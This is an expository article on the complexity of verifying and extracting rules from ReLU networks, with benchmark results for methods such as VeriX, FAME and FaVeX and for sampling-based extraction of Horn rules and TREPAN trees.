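The output is 1 for any assignment that makes every clause true. If no such assignment exists, at least one clause is 0 for every input, so the output is always 0.

Wurm also showed that every exception to a rule has short evidence, which completes the proof that checking rules on ReLU networks is coNP-complete. A list of which ReLUs are active and which inequalities hold is enough evidence, even without the exception's exact values, because the remaining constraints are linear and a linear program can solve them quickly. The result covers simple intervals, M-of-N rules and conditions that combine several features.

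Other logical circuits fit into networks just as easily. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give the example "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which equals

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₃))

for binary inputs. Hardness results for logical circuits therefore carry over to ReLU networks, even if all the weights are −1, 0 or 1.

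### Minimal sets and smallest sets

The deletion loop makes at most one verifier call per feature, so it would find a minimal sufficient set quickly if the verifier were fast. Finding a smallest set would probably still be slow, even with an instant verifier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, extending a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues for networks with binary features. If an algorithm could always find a smallest set with a polynomial number of verifier calls, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

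Some of the difficulty comes from the search alone. Bassan and colleagues also studied a much weaker guarantee, in which the label only has to stay the same when the features outside the chosen set take fixed baseline values, such as black for pixels. Testing a chosen set then takes a single run of the network, but finding a smallest set is still NP-complete.

The problem is still hard if we accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest. For n features, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a sufficient set at most n^(1/2 − ε) times the smallest size, for every fixed ε above 0. (This ε is unrelated to the distance in distance-restricted rules.) For 784 pixels, the square root of n is 28, but the theorem describes growth as n increases and doesn't set a limit for any particular n.

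The deletion loop can do much worse than that. For example, suppose a neuron has 784 binary inputs and a threshold of 783, with a weight of 783 on one input and 1 on each of the others. When all the inputs are 1, the heavily weighted input is sufficient by itself, so it forms a minimal set. But if the loop frees that input first, it has to keep all 783 others, which are also a minimal set.

### Rules that hold for most inputs

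Weakening the guarantee can make the problem harder to solve exactly, because disproving a rule that only has to hold for 95% of cases may require counting exceptions, whereas a single exception disproves an exact rule. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether k features are enough to preserve the label for at least a share δ of the possible values of the others is NPᴾᴾ-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. A theorem Seinosuke Toda published in 1991 implies that NPᴾᴾ contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ.

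The argument that the deletion loop finds a minimal set also fails. In the three-input neuron from the first section, fixing A = 1 gives output 1 for three of the four remaining inputs, or 75%. Fixing B = 0 as well lowers the share to 50%. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, but adding one to a set that works for only 75% of inputs can lower that share. Trying to remove each feature separately is therefore no longer enough to confirm that such a set is minimal.

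Counting is hardest when the true share is extremely close to δ. If the share is assumed to be either at least δ or clearly below it, random sampling can distinguish the two cases with high probability. Wäldchen and colleagues found that this assumption makes the problem easier, but choosing the features remains hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1 − α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1. Simply returning all d features gives a set at most d times the smallest size, so the theorem rules out almost any useful guarantee.

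### Contradictions and gaps in a rule set

Wurm also studied rule sets independently of any particular network. A rule set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules never allow two different outputs for the same input. Both properties are coNP-hard to check when the rules' conditions are arbitrary logical combinations of intervals. For example, the rules "the output is always 0" and "whenever this formula is true, the output is 1" are consistent only if no input makes the formula true.

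If each rule lists fixed values for some binary features, consistency is easy to check by comparing rules in pairs, since two rules conflict only if they give different labels and some input matches both. Gaps, or inputs that no rule matches, are harder to find. An input does not match the rule "if A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the label is 1" if A = 0 or B = 0 or C = 1. That condition is a clause, and an input matches no rule only if it satisfies the corresponding clause for every rule. Checking for gaps in a list of rules with three conditions each is therefore equivalent to 3-SAT.

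With continuous features, a finite, exhaustive set of rules may not exist. Wurm proved that no finite set of interval, M-of-N or multi-feature rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless the output is constant. Where the output varies, one can always alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. A finite set of rules can be enough to determine the network's labels, however. The small ReLU network from earlier gives the label c₁ exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ is at least 4x₂, so two rules determine its labels completely. No finite list of rules with a separate interval for each feature can do this, because each such rule describes a box, and finitely many boxes can't exactly fill the space beside a slanted boundary.

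### One decision or every decision

In 2024 Bassan, Amir and Katz compared how hard it is to compute local explanations, which cover a single input, and global ones, which cover the whole domain. Which kind is harder depends on the classifier and the question.

For a network with hidden layers, a smallest set is easier to find globally. A globally sufficient set fixes the label at every input, so it must contain each feature that can change the label by itself at some input. These features are also enough, because changing the others one at a time never alters the label. They therefore form the only minimal set, which is also the smallest, and finding it takes one verifier call per feature. Each call checks whether two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different labels. The verifier can do this by analysing two copies of the network side by side, as Wurm does to check monotonicity.

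For a single neuron, the global question is harder than the local one. To test whether a set of features is sufficient for one input, one adds up the least favourable contributions of the free features, but finding out whether a feature ever matters may require searching the whole domain. Suppose all the weights are positive whole numbers, feature A has weight 1, and the threshold is t. Then A matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly t − 1. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, although the diagrams from the previous section solve it quickly when the weights are small.

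Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found a similar separation for a different kind of explanation, a small group of neurons that reproduces the network's behaviour. They also found that limiting the network's depth doesn't make such groups easy to find. The same applies to rules, since the 3-SAT construction needs only one hidden layer when the features are binary.

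### Classifiers with cheap explanations

Minimal feature sets are easy to compute for monotone classifiers. One worst-case query is enough to test a set, so the deletion loop needs one query per feature.

A smallest sufficient set can still be hard to find. The previous section's network outputs 1 when every pair of features contains at least one 1. If a feature can belong to several pairs and all the features are 1, a smallest sufficient set is a smallest group of features that includes at least one from every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

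| Classifier | Testing one set | Finding a minimal set | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One sum | Fast | Fast |
| Monotone classifier | One run | Fast | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | One verifier call per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

A network is monotone if raising a feature never changes its output from 1 to 0. Wurm proved that confirming this property in an existing network with binary inputs is coNP-complete. If a formula is false when all its variables are 1, a network that computes it is monotone only if the formula is never true. The savings are therefore most dependable for classifiers whose design guarantees monotonicity.

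A decision diagram also makes each test fast, but building the diagram is hard. A fast way to compile every network into a small diagram would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness suggests that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it leaves open whether the time must grow like 2ⁿ or more slowly. For sharper estimates, theorists often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0.

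In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. The result also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, under which the time for k-SAT (the same problem with k terms per clause) gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as k grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an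 18-page elementary proof in November.

Running-time bounds that assumed ETH are no longer justified. The 3-SAT construction turns n variables into n inputs, so ETH would have implied that checking a rule on a network with n binary inputs takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. That bound may still hold, but this argument no longer proves it. The completeness results above and the earlier limit on membership queries don't depend on ETH, and P versus NP remains open.

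Slightly weaker bounds may replace the lost ones. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. The 3-SAT construction produces a network proportional in size to the formula. Under the paper's framework, the hypothesis therefore implies that no algorithm can check every rule on networks of size L in 2^(L^0.99) steps. The same holds if 0.99 is replaced by any other exponent below 1.

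Brunner and colleagues also note that a stronger hypothesis remains open: for any ε above 0, no algorithm can solve formulas with clauses of any length in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses. One ReLU can represent a clause of any length, so if the hypothesis is true, no method for checking rules is much faster in the worst case than trying all 2ⁿ binary inputs.

The new algorithms don't speed up rule checking on ordinary networks. Using them requires translating the network into a 3-SAT formula, and the standard translation adds a variable for every logic gate. A neuron that adds up 784 black-or-white pixels needs at least 783 two-input gates, so encoding 100 such neurons separately takes more than 78,000 variables. The new bound depends on this number of variables, whereas trying every combination of the network's 784 inputs takes 2⁷⁸⁴ runs.

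Even a much more compact translation would cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) makes this point about some graph problems whose natural encodings use about n log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new bound larger than n. A sparse network that needs only a fixed number of gates per input would benefit in theory, but only at sizes that will never occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima (2026) found in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that the guaranteed running time beats brute force only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion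 digits.

### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

The hardness results cover whole families of networks, so they imply that no fast method works on every network unless P equals NP, but they can't show that a particular network is hard. The proofs also use artificial networks, whose weights the theorist chooses to represent a formula. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take in practice.

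Many narrow classifiers also have too few features for the worst cases to arise. Suppose a network has three continuous features and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs. Each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a plane in the three-dimensional input space, and 100 planes divide that space into at most 166,751 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of active and inactive states that 100 ReLUs could have in principle. A verifier could check each region with a linear program. The number of regions can grow very quickly as features are added, so this limit helps with a small clinical model but not with an image classifier.

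Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that we know too little about the networks people want to interpret to justify narrower assumptions. That is a good reason to start with the worst case, but they also suggest, more boldly, that experiments support treating it as a lower bound on real-world difficulty. In the experiments they cite, existing methods for identifying important groups of neurons often disagreed or gave unfaithful results. This is evidence against those methods, but it doesn't show that a fast and reliable method is impossible for trained networks.

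Exact rules call for caution because they also cover combinations of values that never occur in the training data, and good performance on natural data is little evidence of how the network behaves on them. A network could classify every test image correctly and still contain a few thousand neurons that change the label only when some unusual pattern satisfies a difficult formula. Jane Street's puzzle network shows that people can build such a condition by hand. It does not show whether ordinary training produces anything comparable, and theorists have no accepted mathematical description of a "typical trained network" from which to prove an answer.

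## How large a network can exact methods handle in practice?

The size limit depends on how much one wants to prove. For networks with up to about a hundred activations, current methods usually find a minimal sufficient set in seconds or minutes. For a network with 230,000 activations, they can still prove that a set is sufficient, but this takes hours and the set covers most of the image.

Most of the experiments use small images from three standard datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 features. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 contains ten kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes. Both use colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The experiments generally fix or free a pixel's three colour values together, so each colour image has 1,024 features.

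### Activations, parameters and pixels

The deletion loop's running time is roughly the number of verifier calls times the average time per call. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) explained the decisions of a digit recogniser with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. A call on a version with 90% of the neurons took about a quarter of a second, so 784 calls should take a little over three minutes. Explaining a decision of the full network took 208 seconds on average.

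The number of pixels determines the number of calls to the verifier. How long each call takes depends mainly on the activations, as De Palma and colleagues note. More activations can multiply the number of cases the verifier considers, while more weights only add arithmetic to each case.

De Palma and colleagues tested four sizes of network. The counts below are for colour images.

| Network | Activations | Parameters |
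|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 31,000 |
| Two hidden layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 157,000 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 24,600 | 218,000 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 230,000 | 17.2 million |

The second and third networks have similar numbers of parameters, but the third has about 250 times as many activations. A convolutional layer applies the same small group of weights at every position in the image, so it adds many activations and few parameters. (The two convolutional networks also had special training for robustness, which makes proofs easier than on ordinary networks of the same size.)

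The number of parameters still affects how much memory a verifier needs, because leading verifiers calculate their bounds on a graphics processor that has to hold the network's weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds.

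### Why different epsilons forbid direct comparison

A small change in epsilon can greatly change the results. When Bassan and colleagues raised it from 0.7% to 1.2% of the brightness range on their digit recogniser, the average set grew from 59 to 219 pixels and the average time from 53 to 110 seconds. The MNIST experiments in this section use values of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%, and some have no limit, so a smaller set in one paper than in another is not evidence of a better method.

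A larger epsilon doesn't always slow the search. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that as the region grows, bounds become looser but counterexamples become easier to find.

The number of pixels that must be fixed also depends on the network. For traffic signs, De Palma and colleagues had to fix 287 pixels at an epsilon of 10% in their network with 100 activations, but 352 pixels at an epsilon of only 5% in the one with 20 activations. The larger network seems to be more robust, so more of its input pixels can vary.

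Run times also depend on the verifier and the computer. Bassan and colleagues report 36 seconds per image for the aircraft taxiing network on which *VeriX* had taken 8,815 seconds. But the two systems use different verifiers, so these figures don't show how much of the speedup comes from the new method. The most informative comparisons keep the network, images, epsilon and verifier the same.

### Trying cheap bounds before calling a solver

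Gomes and colleagues set no epsilon, so their rules hold whatever values the free features take within the domain. Before each solver call, they use interval arithmetic to bound every neuron, and sometimes these bounds are enough to prove the rule, making the call unnecessary.

Their example network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and two outputs, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The domain is x₁ from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5. At x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, the first output is higher. If x₂ is free, h₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The first output is then at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, which proves that x₁ alone is sufficient.

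If x₁ is free instead, the intervals only show that the first output is at least 0.2 and the second at most 0.9, so the program has to call the solver. The intervals also show that h₁ is always active, so the solver needs a binary variable only for h₂. On most of the larger networks, the interval step removed more than half of the binary variables.

Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the original MILP method of Ignatiev and colleagues. Both methods give the same minimal sets. The table shows the average time per input, calculated from the reported totals.

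| Dataset | Features | Network | Inputs | Original method | With bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar signals | 60 | 8 layers of 12 neurons | 21 | 7.7 s | 2.8 s |
| Small digit images | 64 | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 180 | 19.5 s | 2.1 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 73 s | 122 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 459 s | 126 s |

The method is slower on the smaller MNIST network because calculating the bounds takes longer than the solver calls it replaces. Gomes and colleagues describe this overhead as minimal, but it appears substantial on the larger MNIST network, where total solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 but the whole computation still took 2,513 seconds. Almost all the remaining time is spent outside the solver, so a faster solver would hardly help.

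Unlimited changes are harder to handle on wider networks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested VeriX with an epsilon of 100% on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer. VeriX failed on most image tasks but performed well on medical datasets. Since medical records usually have far fewer features than images, rules without a distance limit may be practical for some clinical models even when they are impractical for image classifiers of similar width.

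Some methods avoid testing every feature by producing a different kind of rule. SpEXplAIn, which extracts a general condition from a proof, needs only one verifier call per explanation. However, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports that SpEXplAIn's running time rises more steeply with network depth than VeriX's. The resulting rules can also be too long to read. The formulas in the 2026 paper on neuron activations can each take up hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a VeriX explanation.

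### Proving the rule on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues speed up each call by shrinking the network. They replace each neuron in a group with the range of values it can take for the allowed inputs. For each label, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If the original label's range lies above all the others, the rule is exact for the original network too.

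Suppose a label stays the same as long as h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃ is positive. For the allowed inputs, h₁ lies between 4 and 6, h₂ always equals h₁ − 4, and h₃ lies between 0 and 1. If the program replaces h₂ and h₃ with their ranges, the lowest value it can guarantee is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, so it can't prove that the label stays the same. If it instead replaces h₂ with h₁ − 4, the expression becomes 8 − h₁ − h₃, which is at least 1, so the proof succeeds even though h₃ is still only a range.

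The program starts with 10% of the neurons. If it can't prove that a pixel can be free, it looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the label changes, the pixel stays fixed. Otherwise, the program restores another 10% and tries again. Given enough time, it returns the same set as the ordinary deletion loop.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Average time, original network | Average time, shrunken network | Time limit | Set size at the limit |
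|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 → 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 → 308 |
| GTSRB | 1% | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 → 231 |

The times are averages over 100 images. The last column shows how many pixels were still fixed when time ran out, first with the original network and then with the shrunken one. The sets from the shrunken network are smaller only because the faster method had tested more pixels by then.

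The traffic-sign network benefits most because its calls are the slowest. Cutting the network from 90% to 10% of its neurons reduced the average call from 15.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with a drop from 0.25 to 0.08 seconds for MNIST. On a language task with few activations, the total time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 networks. It cut the time needed to compute explanations by 29% on the small network, 25% on the medium one and 29% on the large one. They expect larger models to benefit more, but in this test the method didn't slow the growth in computing time as networks got larger.

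Sampling is still far faster than proof. Anchors, a sampling method, took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of the pixel sets it returned were sufficient.

### Freeing many pixels at once

Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, reduces the number of calls by using linear bounds to find a group of pixels whose combined effect is too small to change the label. But these bounds are very loose when every pixel in the image can vary.

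FAME therefore begins with a smaller region, in which at most m pixels differ from the original image. The bounds are tighter there, and FAME can use them to free any group of up to m pixels that passes the test. In the next round, it lets the freed pixels and at most m others vary, and calculates new bounds. It tries different values of m in each round and keeps the largest group it finds. When no more groups pass, it tests the remaining pixels with the same kind of bounds.

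The result is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. A second stage quickly searches for counterexamples that confirm that some pixels are necessary, then runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the remaining pixels.

VeriX+, which is also the baseline, improved on VeriX. VeriX took 175 seconds to find an average set of 181 pixels for digits at an epsilon of 5%. Wu and colleagues report that VeriX+ cut the time by 90% on MNIST and the set size by 38% on traffic signs.

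Boumazouza and colleagues drew 100 images from each dataset and averaged over those whose label could change within an epsilon of 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, first stage | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
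| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's sets are larger than those of VeriX+, although both methods aim for minimal sets. The sizes can differ because a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible, and the two methods free pixels in a different order. A single round of FAME on the same network took about one second and left only 243 pixels fixed, with no guarantee of minimality, so a set that is not proved minimal can be smaller than one that is.

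The last row shows how long a proof of minimality can take. The first stage took 7 seconds. The second took about 131 more and removed no pixels on average, so it only confirmed that the sets were already minimal.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe these networks as medium to large. In the architectures they list, however, each of the four has only 20 ReLUs.

The FAME experiments also included a much harder network, ResNet-2B, which has a few thousand ReLUs and shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. They covered 100 CIFAR-10 images with an epsilon of 2/255, or two brightness levels. One round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image.

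The paper gives an average of 241 free pixels for the full first stage, which adds the individual tests. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier average, since the individual tests can only free more pixels. The 241 figure is for "the full dataset", so the two averages may cover different images. Both averages leave more than half the image fixed. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, so nobody has proved that the fixed pixels are all necessary.

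### Reusing proofs and counterexamples

Successive calls in the deletion loop are nearly identical, because each usually adds just one or a few free pixels. FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues, uses this similarity in two ways.

The first is to reuse the structure of earlier proofs. When a branch-and-bound call finishes, FaVeX saves the final list of cases and starts the next call from it, instead of repeating the splits that produced it.

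The second is to reuse the results of earlier counterexample searches. FaVeX starts from the input that came closest to changing the label in the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixel. This covers a tiny but promising part of the allowed region, and a graphics processor can try 128 starting points at once.

The table shows how the average time over 100 images fell as De Palma and colleagues added each technique.

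| Method | 20 activations, MNIST, epsilon 10% | 100 activations, CIFAR-10, epsilon 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 182.6 s | 468.2 s |
| Binary search | 65.2 s | 197.6 s |
| Adding saved cases | Not used | 110.9 s |
| Adding the narrower counterexample search | 26.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Adding the switch to single tests | 21.2 s | 13.9 s |

The set sizes are the same in every row, 70.9 pixels for MNIST and 204.2 for CIFAR-10. Reusing proofs did not contribute to the MNIST result, because a MILP solver handled each call on that network and left no saved cases to start from. Most of the gain came from binary search and the narrower search for counterexamples.

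FaVeX's speed advantage shrinks on larger networks. Compared with testing one pixel at a time, it was 8.6 times faster on the smallest MNIST network but only 1.8 times faster on the largest. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it took 5% less time. Reusing saved cases hardly helped on the convolutional networks, probably because they have so many ReLUs that a split useful for one call is unlikely to be useful for the next. Binary search was usually slower there than testing pixels one at a time, because so many pixels had to stay fixed that few batches could be freed.

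### Seven hours without a counterexample

De Palma and colleagues explained three CIFAR-10 images with the 230,000-activation network, using an epsilon of 16/255 and a limit of 60 seconds per verifier call. A standard explanation took about seven hours (25,487 seconds) per image and kept an average of 731 pixels fixed. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so it confirmed none as necessary.

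Under an alternative definition that lets unresolved pixels vary in later tests, each image took 6,533 seconds to explain. The verifier found counterexamples for an average of 467 pixels and left an average of 266 unresolved. For three MNIST images at an epsilon of 25%, the time fell from 14,318 to 4,447 seconds, with 207 pixels confirmed and 249 unresolved.

The CIFAR-10 rule is no shorter, since it still fixes 733 of the 1,024 pixels. As in the breast cancer example, the counterexamples may depend on changes to unresolved pixels, so they don't prove that the rule needs all 467 confirmed pixels.

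### What "minimal" means after a timeout

If the verifier times out, the set of features is still sufficient but may not be minimal. Which features it includes then depends partly on the verifier, the time limit and the computer's speed.

Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge that the result of FAME's first stage is minimal only relative to the verifier. The linear bounds can't free any of the remaining pixels individually, though a stronger verifier might. De Palma and colleagues define a "verifier-optimal" explanation in the same way. If the verifier settles every query, such an explanation is an ordinary minimal set.

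Bassan and colleagues prove that their method returns a minimal set, but the proof assumes that the last test, on the full network, is always correct. Two of their three main networks use sigmoids, smooth S-shaped activation functions that their verifier can only bound from above and below. If those bounds are too loose, an unnecessary pixel can stay in the set even when the verifier doesn't time out.

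Seemingly unimportant settings can affect the result too. De Palma and colleagues raised the limit on saved cases from 25 to 500 while keeping the network and images the same. The average number of confirmed pixels for MNIST on the largest network fell from 207 to 186.

Time limits also hide some of the growth in difficulty, because harder calls leave more pixels unresolved instead of sharply increasing the running time. Between De Palma and colleagues' two convolutional networks, the average number of unresolved MNIST pixels rose from 94 to 249 at the same epsilon. Running times are therefore hard to interpret without the number of unresolved features.

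### The largest cases so far

The table lists the largest cases in these experiments, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. Every set is sufficient.

| Guarantee | Network | Fixed features | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free features can take any value; set is minimal | Sonar signals, 96 neurons (Gomes and colleagues) | Not reported | 2.8 s |
| Same guarantee, with the most features | MNIST, 48 neurons (Gomes and colleagues) | Not reported | 126 s |
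| Changes up to epsilon (1%); set is minimal | GTSRB, convolutional, 20 ReLUs (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 322 of 1,024 | 138 s |
| Changes up to epsilon (2/255); minimal if no call timed out | CIFAR-10, 100 ReLUs (De Palma and colleagues) | 204 of 1,024 | 14 s |
| Changes up to epsilon (1%); minimal if the verifier's bounds were tight enough | GTSRB, convolutional, sigmoid (Bassan and colleagues) | 231 of 1,024 after 10,000 s | 10,235 s |
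| Changes up to epsilon (2/255); minimality unproved | CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 548 or 783 of 1,024, depending on the reported average | About 32 minutes for the repeated rounds |
| Changes up to epsilon (16/255); 266 pixels unresolved | CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLUs (De Palma and colleagues) | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

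## What is lost when a rule only has to hold almost always?

Proving a rule becomes slow or impossible as networks grow, but running a network on random inputs still takes little compute. Many methods therefore accept rules that may have exceptions and use sampling to show that the exceptions are rare. How useful this guarantee is depends on which inputs the sample contains.

### Replacing the equivalence query with random tests

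In 1988 Angluin proposed replacing the equivalence query with a test that runs the network on random inputs and compares its labels with those of the learner's draft rules. Any input where they disagree serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner stops.

Suppose the draft is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs. (Here ε is an error rate, not the distance in distance-restricted rules.) The probability that m random inputs all miss the errors is then below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). A learner may ask many equivalence queries, and each one gives a bad draft another chance to slip through. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* therefore allows the i-th query a failure probability of only δ/2ⁱ, so that the total stays below δ however many queries there are. Solving for m gives

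m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the first query takes 369 random inputs and the hundredth takes 7,232. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so the same query takes as many random inputs for a network with 16 features as for one with 784.

Near-perfect accuracy takes many queries, however. Ruling out a single exception for a network with 30 binary features would take about 4 billion random inputs, nearly four times as many as the full table contains. The same paper tested its learner on a dataset of 101 animals, whose features obey a minimal complete set of 141 rules. The learner found 24 rules after about 60,000 queries with ε at 1%, and 95 rules after 53 million queries with ε at 0.01%.

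The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a network with 30 binary features outputs 1 only when ten particular features are all 1. This happens for one input in 1,024, so the draft rule "the output is always 0" has an error of about 0.1% under uniform sampling. It has a 70% chance of passing the first test of 369 inputs, and it meets the 1% standard even though it omits the condition that makes the network output 1.

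### Horn rules from a clinical network and from language models

Researchers have used this approach to extract Horn rules, which have any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, such as "if A and B are true, then C is true". Horn rules are easy to reason with, and in 1992 Angluin and two colleagues published a fast algorithm for learning them from queries.

Horn rules can't describe every network, though. If two inputs satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the input that has a 1 exactly where both do. The three-input neuron breaks this pattern because it outputs 1 when only A is 1 and when only B is 1, but 0 when all three inputs are 0. The tightest Horn description of the inputs with output 1 is "if C, then A" and "if C, then B". This description wrongly includes the all-zero input, and more queries can't remove the error.

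Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, started with the records of 165 liver cancer patients. They divided the numerical features into low, middle and high ranges and added a negated copy of each variable, which gave 204 binary variables. They then turned the patient records into rules and trained a network on randomly generated, partly filled-in records to recognise which ones obeyed those rules.

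The learner was limited to 100 equivalence queries and took about 60 hours. Its rules typically had about 40 conditions each and disagreed with the network on 5.8% of random test inputs. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the network rejects a random record, because an empty rule set would be wrong only on the rejected records. It is also only a measurement, because a learner that stops at a query limit, before a draft has passed its test, has no guarantee of accuracy.

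Persia and Ozaki considered the theoretical sample size of around 2²⁰⁴ infeasible and used a smaller one. But their formula has to hold for every possible rule set at once. If the learner draws new random inputs for each draft, the formula above is enough, and it requires far fewer inputs than even their reduced sample. The extra inputs still helped in practice, because the network rejected relatively few records, so small samples often contained no counterexample and the learner stopped with few rules or none.

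Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, extracted rules from four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that predict missing words. They gave each model sentences such as "____ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer" and recorded whether it preferred "he" or "she" for the blank. This made each model a narrow classifier with two labels.

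With a limit of 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. According to these rules, the models never choose "she" for a priest, mathematician, footballer or banker, and never choose "he" for a nurse. Each run took 12 to 16 hours, but there were at most 660 different sentences. Each sentence combined one of five time periods, one of nine continents and one of ten occupations, and even if any of these could be left out, that makes only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 combinations. Running each model on all of them would have shown whether the rules had any exceptions.

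### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, the best-known early method of this kind, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN approximates a network with a decision tree. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because few training examples reach it. TREPAN can create more examples and use the network to label them.

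To add a branch, TREPAN generates random inputs that would reach that point in the tree, choosing each feature's values about as often as they occur in the training data. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a test, which may be an M-of-N condition. It first expands the branch that accounts for the largest share of the inputs the tree gets wrong. It stops expanding a branch when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there have the same label, so even a finished branch can have exceptions. In the original experiments, the trees had at most 15 internal nodes.

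Fidelity is the share of test examples for which the tree and the network give the same label.

| Task | Fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned directly from the data (C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
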